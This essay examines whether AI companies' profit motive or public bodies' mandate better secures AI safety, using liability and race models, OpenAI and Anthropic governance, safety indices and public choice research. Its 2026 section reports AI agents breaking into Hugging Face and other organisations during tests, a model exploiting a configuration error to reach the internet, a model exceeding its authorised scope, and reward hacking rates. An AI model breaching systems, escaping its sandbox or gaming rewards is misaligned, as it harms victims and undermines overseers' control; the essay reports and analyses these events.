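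The form of the payments may matter more than their size. In 1987 each owner would have paid up to $5 million after an accident anywhere in the industry, and the owner of the damaged reactor would have paid no more than the others. Dubin and Rothwell calculated how soon a profit-maximising company would install a new safety system under different rules. With the $5 million payment, it would wait 3.81 years. Raising the payment to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.58 years, but adding a 30% discount for reactors that had the system cut it to 1.65 years. These figures come from a model with assumed costs and accident rates, not from observed behaviour, but they suggest how much a rule could change a private firm's conduct without changing its owners or its profit motive.

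Firms also suffer directly from their own accidents. Dubin and Rothwell note that the public's losses from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 may have been smaller than those of the company that owned the reactor, whereas Chernobyl caused enormous damage outside the plant. The claim that most of the harm falls on others therefore holds for only some accidents, and is most plausible for the catastrophes that people fear most from AI.

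### One developer, two decisions

Suppose that delaying a new model would cost its developer $2 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. The delay would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, which is more than the developer would give up. But the developer is worth only $100 billion and can't lose more than that, so the delay reduces its own expected loss by only 0.5% of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. Since this is less than the $2 billion cost of the delay, the developer releases the model.

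Now suppose a regulator might order the developer to shut down its service, which would cost it $60 billion, and the delay would also cut the chance of such an order by five percentage points. That reduction is worth another $3 billion to the developer. The delay is now worth $3.5 billion and costs $2 billion, so the developer waits, even though its executives are as selfish as before.

The threat of a shutdown order works only if the regulator can tell a careful developer from a careless one. The delay is profitable only if it reduces the chance of a shutdown order by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the regulator shut down services more or less at random, or never, the delay would hardly change that chance, and the developer would release the model without waiting.

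A negligence rule could have the same effect as the order. Suppose the chance of disaster is 3% if the developer releases the model at once and 2.5% if it waits, and courts would not hold the developer liable if it had waited. Waiting would then remove the developer's whole 3% chance of losing $100 billion, which is worth $3 billion to it. Even without a regulator or a negligence rule, a developer worth more than $400 billion would choose to wait if courts could trace the disaster to its model and make it pay.

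The example favours the design claim, because powers and penalties change the outcome while ownership stays the same. But it requires a regulator that is competent and willing to act, which we can expect if the public-good assumption is true.

### Races between developers

Competition can undermine safety even when only the competitors would be harmed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) with a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The safety level is the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

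A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't mind who wins safely when e is 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2, and the winning AI causes a disaster four times out of five. If e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the follower chooses 0.2. The follower has no reason to go lower. If it cut its safety slightly and won, it would score just under 0.2, but if it let the leader win, it would score half of 0.4, which is 0.2.

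More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that better information about capabilities can increase it too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

The model doesn't include money, so it applies to two defence ministries as well as to two companies. Hostile governments could easily have a higher level of enmity (e) than companies that share many of the same investors. If two rival states each took over their own AI industry, the profit motive might disappear while the race became more dangerous. However, the model is simple, with a single winner and no overseer that could punish a team for cutting corners.

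### Leung's case for leadership by companies

In her 2018 talk, Leung based an optimistic conclusion about companies on a pessimistic view of their motives. She argued that states are ill-equipped to lead in the early stages of AI governance, that private AI labs are better placed to do so, and that the labs have or can be given incentives to lead in a way that benefits society.

She accepted the usual reasons for preferring states: only they can pass laws, and they have an explicit mandate and incentive to provide public goods that nobody else will. But she argued that technology changes faster than legislation, AI companies and their markets cross national borders, and governments lack the expertise to judge an uncertain technology. As a result, governments either regulate too early out of fear or do too little too late. Companies, she said, have the experts, see new developments first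 and already work across many countries.

Her argument assumes that companies are "structured to care about profit", not that they are kind. It relies on public opinion, employees and the fear of costly regulation to make socially good conduct profitable. She grants both assumptions about motive, that firms seek profit and that states are set up to serve the public. She prefers firms to lead because she thinks that they are more competent and that outside pressure can correct their incentives.

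Part of her argument depends on the public-good assumption. She expects firms to avoid regulation by doing what regulators would want, which benefits the public only if regulators want what is good for it. The remaining incentive she describes is that firms need stable markets and societies, so a far-sighted firm should want to avoid catastrophe. The race model suggests that this may not be enough, because its teams give up safety to win even though every team loses everything in a disaster.

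Leung accepted that companies can't govern AI alone, because they can't pass laws and independent organisations are often better at monitoring whether companies keep their commitments. She wanted companies to lead governance, with the public involved and able to hold them to account. Strictly speaking, she was arguing that companies should lead the design of the rules, which doesn't require trusting them to check their own models.

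One online commenter accused her of attacking a straw man, arguing that modern regulation need not consist of rigid rules that soon go out of date. A government can set broad principles and leave the details to experts, let firms choose their methods as long as they demonstrate safety, or make senior managers personally responsible. If that is right, slow legislation is a weaker reason to let companies lead. Governments can also hire experts, and since 2018 the British and American governments have set up institutes to test AI models.

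Another commenter thought she had conceded too much to states. On this view, a company's influence over rules is justified because people freely choose its products and so endorse its expertise, much as a large shipping company deserves a say in port standards. But that defence doesn't cover externalities, because a criminal can use an AI model to harm people who never chose to buy anything from its developer.

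An audience member worried that AI labs are not democratic and might not share the public's sense of right and wrong. Leung answered that one could accept less democracy in return for speed and better-designed rules. She was also somewhat hopeful because there were few important labs, and a few founders are easier to persuade than a whole industry. She was also encouraged that some founders had spoken publicly and consistently about these issues. But she admitted she didn't know what the public could do if a lab went the wrong way.

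## How AI companies have acted when safety cost them money

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected profit to influence their companies and tried to limit that influence. Each company gave a separate body power over who runs the business, and the body's members were not supposed to profit from it. In 2026 both companies also stopped some of their work after safety failures, and Meta said it had delayed a model. Each decision could be a counterexample to the strong profit assumption, but only if the company didn't expect to eventually gain from its caution.

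### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. Investors could earn capped returns, but the non-profit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

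The board used this power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

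The evidence is mixed on whether Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI was a victory of profit over safety, as people often claim. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 the company reported that the firm had attributed it to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check the finding. The episode shows more clearly that the board's power was limited. The directors could dismiss Altman without any investor's consent, but they couldn't make the staff stay, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them.

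OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025, a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" about its plans. By then it had agreed to leave the non-profit in control of a new public benefit corporation.

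Jennings announced in October 2025 that she would not object to this version, in return for several commitments. The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary law of public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the two. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

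The independence of this control depends on who sits on the two boards. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two non-profit directors, including the committee's chair, who do not also serve on the company's board. All the other directors may serve on both, so most of the non-profit's directors can be supervising themselves. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman might count as a failed attempt to do so.

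The committee also can't cancel OpenAI's financial commitments. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). A long halt to releases would leave the company with less income to pay for it.

OpenAI's non-profit kept control in 2025 largely because two elected officials had the power to obstruct the deal. The company stayed privately owned after they intervened, but the rules its directors must follow changed, which supports the design claim. The outcome also gives some support to the view that public officials can be trusted, since nobody inside OpenAI had managed to stop the original plan.

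### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on a group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds Class T stock, which earns no money but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the original design, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company met fundraising targets. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the trustees could elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

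Anthropic says it designed the arrangement to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. Its board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, but it can be short. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter gave them five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes.

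Most of the remaining power belongs to the seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for prospective investors, a company they own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trustees don't choose. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote that company, even if they all vote together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder who remains at Anthropic has one vote on how to use the share.

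Anthropic's public shareholders can't dismiss executives for giving up profit, as Friedman expected shareholders to do, so they have little power to punish the company for a costly delay. But this protects the founders whatever they choose, and the Trust may not be able to stop them. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. He adds that the Trust seems to be a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

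If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's charter contains something like the weakness that OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. The weakness is that people whose wealth depends on the share price can defeat the body that is supposed to ignore that price. Employees might use that power to resist a reckless director as easily as a cautious one, but they have a financial interest.

The trustees are best known so far for appointing directors. They have not had a public confrontation with management like the one at OpenAI, so nobody knows whether their power would hold in one. The Trust was already operating when Anthropic made its most important retreat on safety.

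### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. The company promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now writes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

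Here Anthropic gave up a safeguard to avoid a possible future cost. It made the change publicly, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, urges the company to reverse it. But the pledge was voluntary, and nobody outside Anthropic could penalise it for dropping the pledge. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

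A pure profit motive predicts this decision, but so does the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which leaves out money. In that model, a team with almost no lead takes almost no care. Anthropic's new condition is worded much like this result. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead, and someone could sincerely believe that.

Still, the old pledge was valuable because it applied even when pausing would hurt the company. A company that promises to pause only when it is well ahead is free to continue when the race is closest, which is when the danger is greatest according to the model.

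Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But none of the companies offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that their offers apply only if several companies in several countries stop at once under verifiable terms.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract and angered a powerful customer, even though no regulator would have punished it for agreeing. Someone who assumes companies act for profit could reply that the refusal pleased Anthropic's engineers and its other customers.

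The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that he did not know how the armed forces had used the company's system in one such attack, but said the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

### Pauses after the 2026 breaches

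In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR later found that about 700 agents had joined in.

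OpenAI responded by pausing, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for success. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI lost time in a close race but kept selling its existing models, so the pause probably cost it little immediate income. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A company that cared only about profit could easily have paused too. The victim had already made the attack public, another attack might have brought lawsuits or regulation, and few businesses would buy agents from a developer that couldn't control them.

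In September an OpenAI model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

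The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That fits the Press Trust of India's date of 20 September for the incident, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents search its research systems for ways out, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. It also barred internet access during frontier model training. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, found further vulnerabilities. OpenAI decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume training and did not need any outsider's approval.

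This pause is harder to explain by public pressure alone, because outsiders might never have learned of the incident. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, which was much smaller than the July attack, and the company could have repaired the fault and restarted the run without telling the public.

But silence had become riskier since July. OpenAI was already reviewing its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, so outsiders had many reasons to ask questions. If, to use invented figures, the pause cost $200 million and an exposed cover-up would have cost $20 billion, even a selfish company would have paused once the chance of exposure passed 1%.

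Anthropic's pause also followed security failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Hugging Face had made its own disclosure two weeks earlier, and by then any developer could expect questions about its tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

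The pause did no obvious damage to Anthropic's sales. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal. It might have grown faster without the pause, and the cost of slower training could appear later. Anthropic's disclosure of the breaches is somewhat better evidence of conscience than the pause, if nobody else was about to reveal them. That is uncertain, because the three victims could have discovered the breaches independently.

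### Releases that OpenAI and Meta held back

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The news came out on 28 September, during the training pause. Two days later Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, so OpenAI risked losing customers by waiting.

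The results came from OpenAI's own tests, so the company seems to have acted on information the public did not have. This makes the decision look more like an act of conscience than the August pause did. However, a model that exceeds its instructions is a danger first of all to the business using it. It might delete a customer's files or send messages nobody approved, so fear of losing customers would also have favoured delay.

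The delay was also fairly short. By December a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on a public safety tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that it had the lowest rate of "reward hacking" (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. If OpenAI used the time to correct the fault, it got a better product as well as a safer one. The result should be treated with some caution because Zico Kolter, whom the Delaware agreement named as first chair of OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan, the firm that runs the tracker. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

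Meta's delay is the hardest to assess. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, three days after Amodei had called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress.

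It counts in Meta's favour that few outsiders could have demanded this delay. But for the same reason, outsiders can't tell how long it lasted, what the company found, or whether the model was otherwise ready to sell. Zuckerberg also had a reason to publicise the delay, since a company that delays voluntarily seems to need less outside restraint. The delay is therefore weak evidence about Meta's motives.

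### Scoring the companies

Individual decisions attract attention because they are unusual. Researchers have scored many companies against the same list of practices to learn how they behave more generally.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models and whether it reports the models' limitations. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

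The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on the security of their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. Weight security is probably the best example. Unreleased weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so even a selfish developer wants to protect them, but it may not want to tell thieves how. The commitment was also a poor fit for some signatories because they largely didn't develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that public information can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. They blame the design of the commitments, which included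 no way to monitor the companies, and recommend that companies publish a report on their actions six months after making such promises.

The Future of Life Institute's index measures quality as well as disclosure. Its July 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered public documents, news reports and survey answers, and seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the areas they knew. The overall score is the average across areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

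| Company | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
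| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Companies did worst on "existential safety", which here means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The experts called even the constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". They also found that reassuring statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match what those companies did commercially or how they responded to proposed laws.

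The institute admits that it depends on what companies disclose, can't verify their claims and may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, so two experts could grade the same evidence differently. The indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a careful company could decline to do either.

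The index includes evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it omits the breaches and pauses that followed. Neither the index nor Wang and colleagues scored any public bodies, so their results can't be used to test the weak profit assumption.

The index scores count against the idea that commercial ownership determines how a company treats safety. All nine companies in the index sell AI, yet the highest score is eight times the lowest. The two companies with special structures to restrain profit came first and second. Those structures may have helped, but founders who already cared about safety were probably also more willing to create them. Part of the connection between the structures and the scores is automatic, because governance was one of the six areas the experts graded.

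### Conscience or self-protection

Companies might slow down because their leaders don't want to hurt anyone, or because they expect carelessness to cost more. Both motives lead to the same decision when outsiders are likely to find out about carelessness and able to respond. To tell the motives apart, we would need a case where caution was expensive, mainly protected people other than customers, and stayed hidden from anyone who could reward it.

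OpenAI's August pause came after a public attack, so we can infer little about motive from it. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra began with private test results, but it also protected customers. The September pause is stronger evidence that OpenAI was willing to put safety ahead of money, because it stopped far more than the faulty run after an incident it might have been able to conceal. But an 11-day pause is a small sacrifice, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

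Anthropic's refusal over the Pentagon contract is the best counterexample to the assumption that AI companies always choose profit. The refusal was public, so Anthropic may have hoped to gain goodwill from it. But if profit were its only motive, it would have had to expect that goodwill to be worth more than the contract and the government's favour combined. That is possible, though people who believe it should say what evidence would change their minds. By contrast, the end of the pause pledge suggests that when rivals are close, Anthropic stops acting on whatever conscience it has.

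Some current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps people notice dangerous intentions. Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, say they had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI fired them on 1 October, the day it resumed training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its designs to an outside researcher.

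OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The firings alone don't establish OpenAI's motives, because a conscientious company might also dismiss people who leaked its designs. Anthropic also forbids its staff to share model architectures with METR's evaluators.

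A developer's choice of model design could show whether it would give up money to protect others. Suppose a developer found a design that made its models much better, but rejected it because it hid their reasoning, before any rival or regulator knew. The developer would lose money and get no praise, and most of the protection would go to outsiders, so self-protection would be a poor explanation for the choice. OpenAI's research leaders agree that keeping models' reasoning visible matters, but they say this needs a commitment from the whole industry, the same condition that companies attach to a pause in AI development.

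Anthropic has since made a promise that could be another test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei said it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The company had made a narrower commitment in a filing for investors a few weeks earlier. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

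Anthropic could afford to keep the broader promise for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion from the share sale. Together these would cover the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months about three times over. But its total commitments come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it can pay for them only if its business keeps growing. It could easily afford a pause of several weeks. A year-long pause would be hard to explain by profit alone if Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued and had no recent breach to explain away.

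## The argument that public bodies serve the public

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause risky work and when to resume it. Many people would rather leave such decisions to government, because they expect public bodies to care about the public. Economists know a version of this idea as the public interest theory of regulation. On this theory, governments regulate to correct market failures, such as the externalities that lead firms to supply too little safety. Applied to AI overseers, the argument is:

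1. Public bodies have a mandate to serve the public.
2. The people who work in them want to fulfil it.
3. Elections, courts and legislatures correct them if they stray.
4. So public bodies protect safety better than firms do.

The conclusion claims more than the premises support. An agency could have a public mandate, sincere staff and courts that watch it closely, yet lack the skill to test a frontier model, which was Leung's worry about governments. The premises also don't cover firms, so they can't establish whether public bodies do better than firms. At most, they would show that public bodies are disposed to protect people, which would still be valuable because motive matters most when nobody can observe the testing.

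Public choice theorists doubt that a mandate changes how people behave. They analyse politics with the tools of economics, assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own aims much as buyers and sellers do. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found the school with *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The approach requires only that people keep the same character when they move from a company to a ministry, not that officials be worse than businesspeople.

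### A mandate with many goals

In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson lists three constraints that bind government agencies much more tightly than private organisations. An agency can't lawfully keep its earnings for the benefit of its members, can't hire and spend as its managers prefer, and must serve goals it did not choose.

The rule about earnings strengthens the case for public overseers, since the staff of a government institute get no share of the profits when a model goes on sale. The limits on hiring and spending weaken that case, because an institute that can't recruit quickly or pay well may lack competence.

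The main difficulty for the argument lies in public bodies' goals. According to Rainey and Jung (2014), scholars agree almost unanimously that public organisations have more numerous, more conflicting and vaguer goals than business firms. In a review of Wilson's book, FEE, an American free-market organisation, mentions duties beyond an agency's main work, such as buying American-made products, rehabilitating prisoners and protecting the environment.

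AI laws also combine several goals. The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act is to promote the uptake of AI while protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, as Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Experts disagree about the goals too. In 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), AI policy specialists named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but some experts also wanted innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty.

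The premise that public bodies have a mandate to serve the public is true but fairly weak, because an agency can have that mandate without any instruction about how much risk to accept on the public's behalf. An official who rushes a model through testing because it might speed up medical research could sincerely claim to be fulfilling the mandate.

Wilson's view of agencies also challenges the design claim. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012), he saw agencies that worked as lucky accidents and doubted that anyone could improve an agency by plan or design. If he was right, a law that carefully specifies an overseer's powers and incentives may change its conduct less than reformers hope. But Wilson also thought that constraints make agencies behave differently from firms, and legislatures can alter at least some of those constraints.

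### What officials want

The American economist William Niskanen assumed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because pay, status and power tend to grow with it. Since the agency knows what its work costs and the legislators who fund it mostly don't, it can offer them a package to accept or refuse as a whole.

Suppose each safety test costs $5.5 million. The first test is worth $10 million to the public, and each further test is worth $1 million less than the one before. The public does best with five tests, which are worth $40 million and cost $27.5 million. But ten tests are worth $55 million and cost $55 million, so legislators who must choose between ten tests and none have no reason to refuse the ten. The agency then does twice as much testing as it should, and the public gains nothing overall.

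The selfish official in Niskanen's theory does too much testing, whereas a selfish firm would do too little. The theory contradicts the premise about officials' motives, but it gives little reason to fear that public bodies neglect safety. This waste would be tolerable in an AI overseer if the tests were good. The danger is greater when politicians reward quick approvals more than thorough tests, because an official who wants a larger budget will then supply quick approvals.

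Other scholars think many officials want to serve. In 1990 James Perry and Lois Wise described "public service motivation", a tendency to respond to motives found mainly or only in public institutions, such as a sense of civic duty. Perry, in *Managing Organizations to Sustain Passion for Public Service*, notes that researchers have also studied these motives as altruism and as "prosocial" motivation, a wish to benefit others. Researchers often measure public service motivation with questionnaires, and people have a reason to make themselves look generous in their answers. Even when public employees do have more of it, they may have developed it at work rather than chosen the work because of it.

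In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (2003), the British policy scholar Julian Le Grand called public-spirited people knights and self-interested people knaves. Policymakers seldom know how many of each an organisation employs, so Le Grand favoured arrangements that give both kinds a reason to do good work. He also warned that treating knights as knaves can damage their motivation. Publishing an AI institute's test methods might be one such arrangement, since knights would be glad to let the public see the methods and knaves would be afraid of looking careless.

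### Two experiments with dice

A dishonest person can lie on a questionnaire, so economists have tried to measure honesty with dice. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that Indian students who cheated at dice were more likely to want government jobs. In the study, 669 final-year students in Bangalore rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results, and earned half a rupee for each point they reported. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about 34% reported totals that only one honest person in a hundred would exceed.

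Students with totals above the group's median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job than those below it, but this gap was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard of evidence. The result was firmer across the whole range of totals, where an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the totals varied) was associated with a rise of 4.2 percentage points in the likelihood of preferring a government job, significant at the 1% level. Students who kept more money for themselves in a game about giving to charity were also keener on government work.

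Hanna and Wang then had 165 government nurses play the dice game. Hanna and another colleague had already checked these nurses' attendance with surprise visits for an earlier study. Nurses with totals above the median were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to be absent while drawing their pay, which suggests that cheating in the game reflects dishonesty outside it. The nurses cheated much less than the students, with only about 9% scoring above the one-in-a-hundred mark, but they were playing at work and for sweets instead of cash.

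*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where honest students were more likely to want public jobs. The 862 participants studied law, economics or political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student silently guessed a number, watched a die roll on the screen, and reported the guess. Each reported correct guess earned about 33 US cents, so students could gain by falsely claiming to have guessed the number that came up.

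An honest student guesses correctly one time in six, or about 6.7 times in 40 rounds. Barfort and colleagues estimated how often each student cheated from the number of correct guesses the student reported, Y:

cheat rate = 6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 correct guesses, for example, has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight job categories cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the others. Students with higher scores for public service motivation also cheated less, which is some evidence that they weren't just flattering themselves on the questionnaires.

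The experiments used different games and asked about preferences instead of following people into jobs. Wang also told The Crimson in 2013 that the Indian results don't necessarily apply elsewhere. Still, money could explain the contrast. Where corruption is common, a government job offers dishonest people extra income. Denmark has very little corruption and pays officials less than private employers do, so people who care most about money take private jobs. Barfort and colleagues found that students who thought pay especially important were less honest and less interested in public work.

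If that explanation is right, the kind of person a job attracts depends on what the job offers rather than on public ownership, as one would expect from the design claim. The Danish students' answers to questions about imaginary wages suggest that higher public pay would attract more dishonest candidates. This is awkward for an AI institute that has to compete with AI companies for staff. However, Barfort and colleagues found no link between honesty and school grades, so an institute could look for able people without expecting them to be less honest.

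Neither experiment supports the premise that people in public bodies generally want to fulfil the mandate. Even the Danish students who preferred public administration cheated more than a third of the time when nobody could catch them.

### How voters, legislators and judges correct an agency

Voters can remove a government but seldom judge a single agency. A citizen who approves of a president's economic policy but dislikes the president's AI policy has only one vote for both. Most voters also can't tell whether a testing institute missed something.

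Legislators know more and can call officials to hearings, but an American agency answers to more than one authority. Congress and the president may want different things, and the courts may order something else again, as FEE explains. Such pressure can correct an agency that has neglected its work, but it can also punish one that has done its work well. The officials who told the Commerce Department's testing unit to stop publishing were using the same political control that the argument relies on to keep public bodies honest.

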